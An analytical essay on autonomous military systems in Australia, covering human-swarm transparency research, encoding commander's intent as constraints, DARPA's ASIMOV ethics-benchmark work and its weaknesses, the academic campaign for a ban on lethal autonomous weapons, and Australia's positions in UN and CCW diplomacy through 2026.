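Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, define transparency more narrowly than Hepworth and colleagues do, as observers' ability to freely observe information about a system. A screen showing the raw sensor readings of all 27 drones would be highly transparent by this definition but not by Hepworth and colleagues', because nobody could interpret it. A contract that only required a "transparent" swarm would let the supplier choose whichever definition was cheaper to meet.

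A shepherd's decisions are easier to explain if they follow readable rules. In *Transparent Shepherding*, Debie, Fernandes Rojas and colleagues propose a form of machine learning that produces such rules, instead of a neural network whose workings are hard to inspect. A rule such as "if the furthest drone is more than 18 metres out, collect it" gives the operator a true reason for the shepherd's action. Readable rules are good for explaining a decision but much less useful for predicting how a swarm will behave. The 2014 model was already this readable, and its makers still had to run it to discover how often it failed.

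### More trust or better-placed trust

Hepworth and colleagues expect transparency to improve situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They expect this in turn to make the human and the swarm a more effective and trustworthy team. Testing this claim about how people behave requires experiments with people.

*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020), by Hussein, Sondoss Elsawah and Abbass, reports a study in which thirty-two people carried out tasks with a swarm under different levels of reliability and transparency. Participants who trusted the swarm more relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency.

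Participants with more trust based on the swarm's reliability were less likely to reject its mistakes, which looks like ordinary automation bias. Those with more trust based on its transparency relied on the swarm more but were also more likely to reject its mistakes, which is the result supporters of transparency hope for.

Measuring trust alone would not have shown this difference. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and three operators use different displays.

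| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | All accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic map | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Persuasive display | 88 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 97 | 89 |
| Informative display | 82 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 84 | 90 |

The persuasive display would score highest in a survey about trust, and it even increases the number of correct decisions. But its user accepts nine wrong recommendations, while the user of the informative display accepts two. That might be fine when the recommendations are about where to search for a lost hiker, but when they are about which vehicles to attack, the seven extra mistakes matter far more than the six right recommendations that the user of the informative display rejected.

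The display showing the distance to drone 14 is more useful than the one showing a confident message, because the distance changes when something goes wrong. The message appears with every recommendation, including the wrong ones, so it can only increase trust.

The experiment is promising but fairly small, and its results about rejections are correlations. Attentive people may both benefit more from a detailed display and be better at spotting errors, in which case the display explains only part of the correlation. Hussein and colleagues concluded that swarms need transparency if people are to take part in decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. That seems right, given the risk of automation bias. But highly reliable swarms are also the hardest to study, because a swarm that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations gives each participant almost no mistakes to catch.

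The Robotic Warfare Blog (2025) goes further and says that designing for transparency moves operators "from blind reliance to informed oversight". Transparency can do this only if operators have the time and means to use what they learn. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines swarms in disaster response, warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard may satisfy a formal requirement by showing confidence scores and reasons while the operator has no real way to check or correct the swarm's classification. It also notes that raw information can overwhelm people, and recommends brief explanations suited to the person's role and the moment.

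The operator with the stalled swarm therefore needs a button that releases drone 14 as well as a message about it. Without the button, a better explanation would help the operator understand the failure, but nobody could stop it. A Defence buyer could test for this by planting faults in exercises and measuring how many the operators catch and fix. That would be much better evidence than a rise in the operators' trust.

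### Turning a commander's intent into constraints

The farm dog in South Australia started work when it heard the command "bring them home". It already knew where home was, and it had been trained to do much that the command didn't mention, such as keeping the flock together.

Armies give orders in a similar way. Under mission command, subordinates receive the commander's intent, along with resources and constraints, and work out how to achieve it. Grounded Curiosity's *Mission Command Algorithms* describes this approach as the basis of good leadership in the Australian Army. If the plan fails, a lieutenant who knows its purpose can make another. Whitworth and Hone (2007) were concerned in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent* that the intent can get lost as orders pass down the hierarchy, even when everyone in the chain is human.

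The Australian Army Research Centre has published a definition of autonomy under which a system selects and carries out actions "towards commander's intent" without continuous direction, within constraints and subject to override. The machine therefore needs some representation of that intent. Hepworth and Abbass address this problem in *Digitising the Commander's Intent*, in the 2026 special issue edited by Assaad and colleagues. According to the Australian Department of Defence, by October 2025 Hepworth was directing the Army office that coordinates the introduction of robotic and autonomous systems.

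*JSwarm* divides the work among a human team that sets the goal, an AI shepherd that decides how to achieve it, a control vehicle that herds the swarm like a sheepdog, and the swarm itself. The humans monitor the AI shepherd and correct it when it departs from what they intended, so they and the AI need a shared language.

Abbass and colleagues based their language for communicating with swarms on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language from the Northern Territory that has only three main verbs, *do*, *go* and *come*. Speakers attach one of these to a root that carries a more specific meaning. The Jingulu for galahs eating grass combines "eat" with "go", because the birds have to go to the grass, and the word for looking at someone combines "see" with "do", because it involves no movement. These three verbs suit a swarm whose members mostly move towards things, move away from them or stay put. An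 order to fetch a stray drone might be "collect-go", followed by the drone's number.

One argument for a small language was that ordinary English is too complex and ambiguous for a machine with a narrow task. Language models have since made it much easier to turn an English sentence into commands, so complexity is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. Ambiguity is still a problem because the order itself is often ambiguous.

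A language also needs agreement about what its words refer to. Baxter, Hepworth and colleagues (2022), in *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming*, propose an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It might specify, for example, that a swarm has members, that a shepherd influences them, and that a swarm counts as collected when every member is inside the limit. They point out that information mostly flows from the swarm to the people, who send back little more than is needed to move it. With shared definitions, people could also send some of their reasoning.

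Suppose a commander gives this order: "Get the swarm behind the ridge by 06:00, so it can warn us if anyone approaches the bridge. Stay clear of the village." An engineer might translate it as follows.

| Part of the order | Machine-readable constraint | What the constraint leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the ridge by 06:00 | All 27 drones within 18 m of the swarm's centre, and the centre within 50 m of a grid point, by 06:00 | Whether 26 drones would be enough |
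| Stay clear of the village | No drone within 500 m of a boundary on the map | Families who have left the village and are camping outside it |
| Warn us if anyone approaches the bridge | At least one camera pointing at the bridge | What to do if fog hides the bridge |

Translating the commander's orders into constraints lets software detect conflicts before launch. If the only route that meets the deadline passes 400 metres from the village, the software can prompt the commander to decide which constraint matters more, whereas a hurried lieutenant might take the route without asking. The constraints also record what the commander ordered.

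The purpose is the part of the order that the constraints capture least well. In fog, the swarm could meet all three constraints while its cameras showed only white and enemy soldiers walked across the bridge. A lieutenant would see at once that the plan had stopped working and send someone closer. The engineer could add rules for fog and smoke, but such rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. Anyone who has to specify goals for general-purpose AI faces the same difficulty.

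Constraints therefore work much better for prohibitions than for purposes. "No drone within 500 metres of this line" is easy to test and enforce, even if the line is in the wrong place. For the rest of the order, the commander could follow a practice from human armies, in which subordinates explain their plan to their superior before they set out. The software could simulate the mission and show what the swarm would do in fog, with a broken drone, or with people camped outside the village. If the simulated swarm stayed behind the ridge waiting for a clear view and never got one, the commander would know that the order needed another instruction.

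## A DARPA project to measure ethical difficulty

Simulating a mission before launch can show a commander what an order has left out. DARPA's Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme also aims to use simulation to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how well an autonomous weapon handles that difficulty. UNSW is one of the programme's seven contractors, and Deane-Peter Baker leads the work there.

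### What DARPA asked for

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out two 12-month phases. Contractors would devise "autonomy readiness levels" for the US Department of Defense's five principles for AI, which are that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These levels would be modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

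Under DARPA's call, contractors have to turn existing principles into tests. The New Republic thought DARPA seemed to have the broader aim of creating unifying principles for machines, like Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

DARPA chose autonomous weapons because it considers lethal ones the hardest case. When it named the contractors, DARPA (2024) stressed that the programme will not build weapons, autonomous systems or the algorithms that run them. The contractors are UNSW, CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, and Systems & Technology Research. CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

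DARPA planned to judge the contractors' benchmarks in three ways:

- *Coverage* is the share of test scenarios that the benchmark can score correctly. The target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second.
- *Repeatability* is how often the benchmark still returns the correct level after small changes to the test, such as a different type of sensor. The targets were 68% and 95%.
- *Compactness* is how far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage. Going from 100 inputs to 40 would score 2.5. DARPA had not yet set a target.

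Coverage of 80% leaves one scenario in five without a reliable score, and those could easily be the hardest. None of the three measures tests whether a weapon with a high score behaves better in the field.

### The contract with UNSW and Arizona State

In January 2025 UNSW (2025) and Arizona State University (ASU, 2025) announced a joint project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Baker's team includes computer scientists at UNSW Canberra, lawyers at UNSW Sydney, and psychologists, engineers and life scientists in Arizona.

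Baker said that international discussion of autonomous weapons had stayed too general, and that the project would evaluate the "specific ethical readiness of particular systems". Years earlier, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting*, Baker (2018) had written that few people in the debate about regulation had a strong grasp of military operations. Testing one weapon on one realistic mission would partly address both complaints.

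The universities did not explain the title in their announcement. "Generative" fits DARPA's demand for software that can produce many variations on a scenario, and "adversarial" suggests a search for the variations in which the weapon fails. Hussein Abbass, whose work on swarms also comes from UNSW Canberra, has long studied this kind of automated search for weaknesses.

No benchmark or weapon score from the project appears to be public as of late 2026. If the contractors started in late 2024 and kept to schedule, the second phase would be ending about now, but DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists no results. DARPA had promised that the work would be public, but in its call for proposals it expected that contractors would need permission before publishing anything.

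The closest thing to a published method is in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025). The paper acknowledges US Department of Defense funding under a subcontract to UNSW but does not mention ASIMOV, so it is probably, but not certainly, connected to the project.

### How much should proportionality count?

Akay and colleagues start from the problem that a simulation may run through thousands of situations, far too many for a person to judge one by one. They would have people choose the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a few options afterwards. In between, software has to set the weight of each measure. They make the very large assumption that someone has already found an acceptable way to measure things like proportionality.

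In their example, light enemy armoured vehicles approach a patrol, and an autonomous weapon detects no civilians. The weapon faces two groups of simulated situations, one in which protecting the patrol matters most and another that is more ethically complex. Each situation gets synthetic scores for force protection and proportionality, and higher scores favour using force.

| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
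|---|---:|---:|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The first method calculates each scenario's share of the variance in each measure. The shares are 7.0/9.5 = 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. It then calculates the entropy of each pair, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is higher when the shares are more equal. The entropies are 0.58 and 0.50, so force protection gets 54% of the weight and proportionality 46%. Scenario 1 scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 and Scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the weapon is better suited to Scenario 1.

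Another method sets each measure's weight according to how far the simulated shares *p* are from the shares *q* that an expert expected, using the formula Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). The expert expected shares of 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection, close to the simulation, but 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality, so proportionality now gets 93% of the weight. The scores become 4.77 and 9.86, which reverses the ranking.

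Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement needs to be part of the process. That seems right, but this formula sets weights by how surprising the results are rather than how important each consideration is. If the expert had predicted the proportionality shares perfectly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero.

The entropy method has a different fault. Akay and colleagues want a measure to count for less if it varies equally in every scenario, but entropy is highest in that case. Their third method gives two measures equal weight whatever the data. These faults are probably fixable, but it would be unwise to use any of these formulas in a decision about a real weapon yet.

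They also suggest giving casualties less weight when they are high in every scenario, because they then barely distinguish the options. This is reasonable for ranking options, but it could hide the best reason for not using the weapon at all.

### Changing one factor at a time

Kitware, another of the seven contractors, presents a fuller method with its partners in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels.

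A user describes a scenario in ordinary English, for instance with one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator, and other software produces up to tens of thousands of variations. Diller and colleagues break the five principles down into 135 things a computer can check, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

Each check has a difficulty rating based on a table of factors. Each factor is rated from 10 to 100, and the *easiest* factor sets the difficulty of the whole check. In one example, a drone detects vehicles from 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2. The easiest factor is the light rain, rated 20, so the whole check is rated 20. The table lets readers see what happens when only one factor changes.

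| Change to the example | Easiest factor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Rain | 20 |
| Fog rises from level 2 to 9 | Rain | 20 |
| Drone climbs from 3,000 m to 6,000 m | Rain | 20 |
| Rain rises from level 1 to 9 | Fog | 30 |
| Test takes place at solar noon | Time of day | 10 |

Thick fog does not change the rating, although it would presumably make the vehicles much harder to see. The rule exists because a drone's success in light rain does not show that it can cope with heavy rain. It is a sensible limit on what a test can certify, but it measures the difficulty of a mission poorly.

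Rain and fog also make objects harder to detect without making the ethical decision harder. DARPA said that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. The complications it listed include enemy deception, a change in the rules of engagement, and civilians close to the target.

Diller and colleagues varied the number and closeness of civilians in their trial but did not publish difficulty ratings for either. If the table had a row for distance, it might rate a family 500 metres from the target at 10 and a family 20 metres away at 100. In light rain, moving the family closer would raise the difficulty only from 10 to 20. Adding a row for time to decide could not raise the difficulty in light rain above 20 either.

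In the trial, a simulated drone searched for targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. It was good at recognising bystanders, enemies and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it was bad at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

A single figure for mission success would have hidden this failure. But none of the listed conditions for engaging a target concerned bystanders, so an engineer might have found the same fault by reading the drone's rules.

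### Whose values count

DARPA's standard is "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations. In practice, these are the five principles, the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Contractors may propose additional principles. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and social implications and is supposed to bring in views from outside the military, but people who live where the weapon might be used have no direct say.

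In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) show why the choice of people matters. Their team, from MIT and the contractor Saab, also had DARPA funding. Their software learns what someone cares about from their choices between pairs of outcomes, then looks for test scenarios relevant to those concerns. In one case it searched for building layouts in which a firefighting drone would do a lot of chemical damage and fire could easily spread.

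In another case, about electricity supply, one stakeholder cared most about areas with poor service and the other about low cost. The software produced different tests for each. A battalion commander and the mayor of a nearby village would probably also want different tests of the same weapon.

The main experiments used a language model in place of the stakeholders, and none involved a weapon. Parashar and colleagues also assume that people report their preferences truthfully and that those preferences don't change, which is doubtful for a commander under fire.

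### The weapon as a tool

Baker told Powell that an autonomous weapon is a tool for carrying out what its commander has judged to be ethical. Schieman also regards it as a sophisticated tool that deserves neither praise nor blame. This view fits Baker's reply to Sparrow, in which people stay responsible for what they release.

On this view, ethical readiness can only mean how faithfully a weapon carries out its commander's decisions. At least part of that is measurable. Suppose the major in the valley forbids any attack within 200 metres of a civilian. Engineers could run 1,000 simulated missions and count how often the weapon breaks the rule.

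But the result would apply only to that weapon under that order. A weapon that can locate people to within 50 metres might be safe enough under a 200-metre rule but dangerous under a 60-metre one. A single readiness level for the weapon would therefore mislead the next commander if their orders were different.

Orders also leave a lot unsaid, as with the swarm that waited in the fog behind the ridge. Testers then have no decision by the commander to compare the weapon's behaviour with. They could fill some of the gaps by asking the commander to choose between pairs of outcomes, as Parashar and colleagues' method allows. Asking a language model instead would defeat the purpose, because for Baker the commander's own judgement is what counts.

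Bad orders pose a harder problem. If the benchmark measured only fidelity, a weapon that obeyed an order to kill prisoners would get a perfect score. DARPA avoids this by including the law in its standard, but then the benchmark measures both obedience and lawfulness, which can conflict. The project's second phase was to include commands that create dilemmas under the law of armed conflict. A weapon with Galliott and Scholz's veto might refuse such a command. It is hard to argue that the weapon would then be doing what the commander decided, even if, as Baker could say, the commander chose a weapon with a veto.

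Akay and colleagues move further from the tool view when they suggest that an autonomous system could use their methods to derive its own weights and then decide whether to fire. A formula would then determine how much proportionality counts, unless the commander had set or approved the weights.

### Baker's doubts about the human in the loop

If the commander's judgement is so important, having a person approve each attack might seem the obvious safeguard. Baker objects that a communications link good enough for approval would also allow remote piloting. But a weak link might be enough for approval and still be useless for piloting, because approving a target may take one photograph and a one-word reply, while flying a drone remotely takes continuous video with very little delay.

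His doubt about whether approval improves outcomes at all is stronger. Automation bias is one reason for it, and the mistakes cadets made in experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues are a reason to worry about unaided judgement too.

Simulations like those in ASIMOV could help settle this. Testers could run the same scenarios with the weapon alone, with an operator who approves each attack, and with a remote pilot, then compare the wrongful attacks. Diller and colleagues tested only the drone. If approval prevented few mistakes, Baker would be right about outcomes, but approval might still make it clearer who should answer for an attack.

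### Designing to the test

Once a readiness level helps to sell a weapon, companies will design their weapons to score well on it. Diller and colleagues' scoring method shows how this could go wrong. In their worked example, a drone faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. Its overall score is the lowest difficulty among the checks it passes, so failing only the easiest check would raise its score from 30 to 50, though a separate figure records how many checks it passed.

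| Result | Score | Checks passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passes all three checks | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the check with a difficulty of 30 | 50 | 67% |

The drone gets a higher score by failing the easiest check. If that check tests whether it holds back near bystanders, the more dangerous drone scores better. A careful buyer would notice the second column, but a politician comparing headline scores might not. A simple fix would be to make some checks compulsory, so that a drone that fails them gets no score.

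DARPA's preference for fewer inputs adds to the risk. Cutting 100 inputs to 40 makes testing cheaper, but it also shows companies which 60 they can ignore. DARPA intends to make the tools open to everyone, which would help outsiders find faults but also let companies rehearse for the tests.

Scenarios generated after a weapon is finished are much harder to rehearse than a fixed list of questions, such as the ones on military law and ethics that *ARMOR 2025* (2026) used to test 21 language models. This is the best argument for the "adversarial generative" approach. However, a search for failures cannot show how common they are. Suppose a weapon makes a serious mistake in 1% of realistic situations, and the search produces 100 scenarios, of which the weapon fails 60. The company could fix those 60 cases and score 100% on the list while the rate of serious mistakes in the field hardly changed.

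A buyer would therefore also need a random sample of the missions it expects, kept secret from the company. Even then, simulation would miss some faults. Diller and colleagues give the example of an unreliable physical kill switch, so a weapon could earn an excellent score even if its kill switch did not work.

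## The academic campaign against lethal autonomous weapons

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, thinks governments should ban autonomous weapons, and since 2015 he has organised researchers and companies to call publicly for a ban. Baker and Abbass, who are on the other side of the Australian debate, also work for UNSW, at its Canberra campus.

Sparrow, another Australian academic, was campaigning before Walsh and helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, in 2009. The main coalition, Stop Killer Robots, dates from 2012 and has more than 240 member organisations in 70 countries, according to SafeGround, the non-profit that coordinates its Australian campaign. The Australian members include Digital Rights Watch, the Medical Association for the Prevention of War, two Quaker groups and the Catholic peace organisation Pax Christi.

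### Three open letters and a boycott

Walsh helped to organise four appeals between 2015 and 2018.

| Date | Addressed to | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Governments and the public | Thousands of AI and robotics researchers | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| August 2017 | The CCW | 116 founders of AI and robotics companies | Protection from the dangers of these weapons |
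| November 2017 | Australia's prime minister | More than 100 Australian AI researchers | Australian support for a ban |
| April 2018 | KAIST, a South Korean university | More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries | A promise not to develop such weapons |

The ban proposed in the 2015 letter was narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests, and would not have covered a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a drone whose pilot picks every target. The signatories expected the weapons they feared to be feasible within years, not decades. They also worried that military uses would turn the public against AI. In *Beware the Killer Robots*, Walsh (2017) said he got involved because there would be an arms race without a ban.

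AI researchers' signatures are good evidence about the technology, because they know more than most people about whether a machine can pick out a person in a crowd. The signatures are much weaker evidence that a treaty would work, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether states would comply with one.

Walsh released the second letter in Melbourne in August 2017, at the opening of a major AI conference. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) also lists nine founders of eight Australian companies. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called the letter the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies on the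 issue. Only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban before.

The letter urges governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but it doesn't call for a ban. The press release did call for one, as Fortune (2017) noticed, and IEEE Spectrum reported the letter as a call for a ban. The letter's vaguer text may have made it easier for founders to sign. Most of them also had little to lose by signing, because few of their companies sold weapons.

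Ten days after the letter's release, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew diplomats' attention to it at an event hosted by Germany, according to a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017). CCW members had already agreed in December 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, and the letter's signatories welcomed that decision. The group's first meeting was due to open on the day the letter was released, but it was cancelled because some states had not paid their UN contributions.

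The third appeal, in November 2017, went to Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, while Canadian researchers sent a similar letter to their own prime minister. Australia did not publicly support a ban. In December 2017 the government announced the TAS centre.

The boycott of KAIST drew a much better response. In February 2018 the university had opened a research centre on military AI with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. In early April Walsh and his colleagues announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week.

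This was the clearest success of the four. The researchers asked one institution for something it could easily grant, and they could withhold something it wanted. But KAIST kept the centre, whose announced projects included navigation for large uncrewed submarines and software that recognises and tracks objects. An arms company can use such software in weapons with or without human control. KAIST could therefore keep its promise and still contribute to the kind of weapon it had promised not to develop.

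The TAS centre covered similar subjects but faced no comparable boycott. Such a boycott would have included Walsh's own employer, UNSW, which was listed as a participant in the centre.

### Scale, proliferation, error and dignity

In their letter, the founders warned of wars on a larger scale than ever, fought "faster than humans can comprehend". The worry about scale is clearest with small drones. A militia with ten pilots and 1,000 armed drones would need 50 hours to send them all if each flight took half an hour and needed a pilot throughout. If the drones found their own targets, the militia could launch them all in an afternoon without anyone having to watch what they did.

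Artillery already lets a few people kill thousands, but cheap drones could let them do it selectively, for example by killing every man of fighting age in a town while leaving the buildings intact. This argument about mass killing is much weaker for large, expensive systems such as Ghost Shark, which Australia will own by the dozen.

Proliferation makes the problem of scale worse. At a UN event described in Truthdig's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Warns U.N. of AI Threat*, Walsh said it would take very little to replace a drone's human operator with a computer. Campaigners there contrasted autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials. The parts for a killer robot, such as a drone bought online and a smartphone, will only get cheaper.

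A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce because they can be built from cheap, ordinary parts. The chemicals in some chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, and the treaty against chemical weapons has not stopped every attack, but it has stopped arms companies from openly making and selling them. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly leave terrorists with dozens of home-made drones instead of thousands of factory-made ones. That would be worthwhile, though a smaller benefit than preventing an arms race.

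The campaign also expects machines to make mistakes. SafeGround warns that biased data could lead them to attack the wrong people and that an error could start an unintended war, and the founders' letter mentions hacking. Much of this depends on how good the technology is, and AI has improved enormously since 2015. The argument is less sensitive to progress when it concerns many machines sharing the same flaw. A conscript who mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle may kill one farmer, but 1,000 drones with a classifier that makes the same mistake may kill farmers across a whole province before anyone notices.

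The fear that these weapons will be incompetent is consistent with the fear that they will be devastating, because a weapon can kill very effectively while being bad at telling which people to kill.

The argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. "You can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die," Walsh said in a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald republished. SafeGround's slogan is "Don't turn people into code." Sparrow's argument about respect is a more careful version, and Baker's reply that the wrong would usually be invisible applies to all three. The campaign needs this argument more than the others because, without it, the case for a permanent ban would weaken as the software improved.

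### The treaty the campaign wants

The campaign no longer asks for a ban on every autonomous weapon. SafeGround's proposed treaty has a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would then prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- those that target people
- those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, for example because their users cannot limit where and for how long they operate, or cannot predict what will trigger an attack

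Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if states followed rules on their design and use. SafeGround doesn't list examples, but this is how the treaty would probably apply to some of the weapons and software already discussed.

| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles | Legal, with duties | It targets objects near the ship, and the crew can switch it off |
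| Loitering weapon over the valley | Prohibited | It targets people |
| The same weapon, set to attack only tanks | Legal, if its users limit the area and time | It targets objects, though with people inside |
| Sea mine with no time limit | Probably prohibited | Nobody can limit how long it operates |
| Ghost Bat firing after a person authorises the shot | Outside the main rules | A person chose the target |
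| Software that recommends people to attack | Outside the main rules | A person formally decides |

The third row depends heavily on what "target" means. A machine that selects a tank as its target can also kill the crew, so the campaign's claim that machines should not decide who lives seems to cover tank crews as well as infantry. The distinction between targeting tanks and targeting people is easier to defend on practical grounds. Sensors can recognise a tank more reliably than an individual fighter, civilians rarely drive tanks, and a crew that wants to surrender can leave the tank, after which a weapon that targets only tanks would not attack them.

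A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would largely not cover AI systems that recommend targets, because an officer still approves each strike, however briefly. Matilda Byrne coordinates the Australian campaign from SafeGround and teaches at RMIT University, which was a founding member of the TAS centre. In *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, Byrne (2026) points to Lavender and the Gospel, Israeli systems that produced lists of targets in Gaza. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) introduces an interview with Sparrow with a similar point, that AI already directs weapons with minimal human oversight. States could also write a rule about decision-support software, but it would have to specify how much checking is enough, and states have struggled to agree on much simpler questions.

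### The case against a treaty

Some Australian academics who work with Defence have replied to the campaign. Galliott answered the 2015 letter within days, arguing that armed forces already had weapons of the kind it would ban. His argument was a fair criticism of the campaign's slogans, but it is weaker against a treaty that permits weapons like the Phalanx and prohibits ones that search for and attack people.

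Baker's point about weapons that can switch between remote and autonomous control is harder to answer, because inspectors would struggle to tell which mode a crew had used. Campaigners could reply that the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors and still gives states a rule to hold each other to. But the Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty for years, and switching a drone to autonomous mode would be much easier to hide than a biological weapons programme.

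A ban could also lead to civilian deaths, if autonomous weapons would sometimes spare people whom frightened soldiers would have killed, as Liivoja thought possible. The campaign's proposal would avoid some of these deaths by still allowing weapons aimed at objects. For weapons aimed at people, the disagreement is partly about values and partly about whether armies would use the extra accuracy to kill fewer civilians or to attack in places they would otherwise have avoided.

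The Australian government's main argument against a treaty is that existing law is enough. If it is, a treaty would either repeat that law or ban weapons that could comply with it.

Existing rules are very general. They require a commander to take feasible precautions before launching an autonomous weapon, but they don't specify how long it may operate or how large an area it may cover. Australian lawyers could set such limits in their own review, but other countries would set different limits or none. A treaty could settle some of these questions in advance. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, of the peace research institute SIPRI, argues that diplomats have got stuck on whether to have a binding treaty at all and need a more nuanced approach.

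### Australia's votes and conditions

Australia has voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons while resisting a treaty. On 2 December 2024 it voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The United States also voted for it, and Russia voted against it. SafeGround complains that Australia and some other states had first worked to narrow the resolution's scope.

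The next vote, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025, was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Byrne reports that Australia again voted yes.

These votes committed Australia to very little. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that it did not call for negotiations on a binding treaty. Australia joined a group of states that said any negotiations would have to take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", a condition that leaves room for a document with no legal force.

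That month, 44 states declared in a working paper that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the existing draft. Byrne criticises Australia for not endorsing it. By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate from the draft, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project.

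Byrne also contrasts Australia's diplomacy with a speech by its foreign minister, Penny Wong, who told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Wong added that countries must together set the rules and establish norms. "Never" is a strong word for Australia to use, because its defence policy does not require a human to approve each attack. The government could say that people make the decision when they launch a weapon within limits, and that norms need not take the form of a treaty.

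Australia's best argument is for keeping negotiations in the CCW's expert group. In May 2025 its delegate, speaking for 21 states, called the group the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept and warned that a process outside it would be a step backwards (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Singapore made the underlying point more bluntly in September 2026, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out.

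The weakness of this argument is that the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block any decision. In a November working paper, Australia (2025) wrote that the CCW was "equipped to address new weapons technologies", but complained that obstruction had cut that year's meeting to a single day.

In the paper, Australia also declared its "unwavering commitment" to ending the suffering caused by anti-personnel mines and praised the treaty that bans them. States negotiated that treaty outside the CCW in 1997, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still led many countries to destroy their stockpiles. Australia's praise for it implies that a treaty can be worth having without the great powers.

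The comparison with landmines has limits. Australia could give up anti-personnel mines without much loss, whereas uncrewed systems are central to its defence plans. Several European countries near Russia also left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026, after deciding they might need mines. States might abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons even faster if an enemy began to win with such weapons.

### The 2026 Review Conference

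The expert group finished its draft on 4 September 2026, ahead of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* gives a machine-generated transcript of a discussion of the result by the group's chair and other diplomats the following week. States had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on the need for "control and human judgment" to comply with the law. Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

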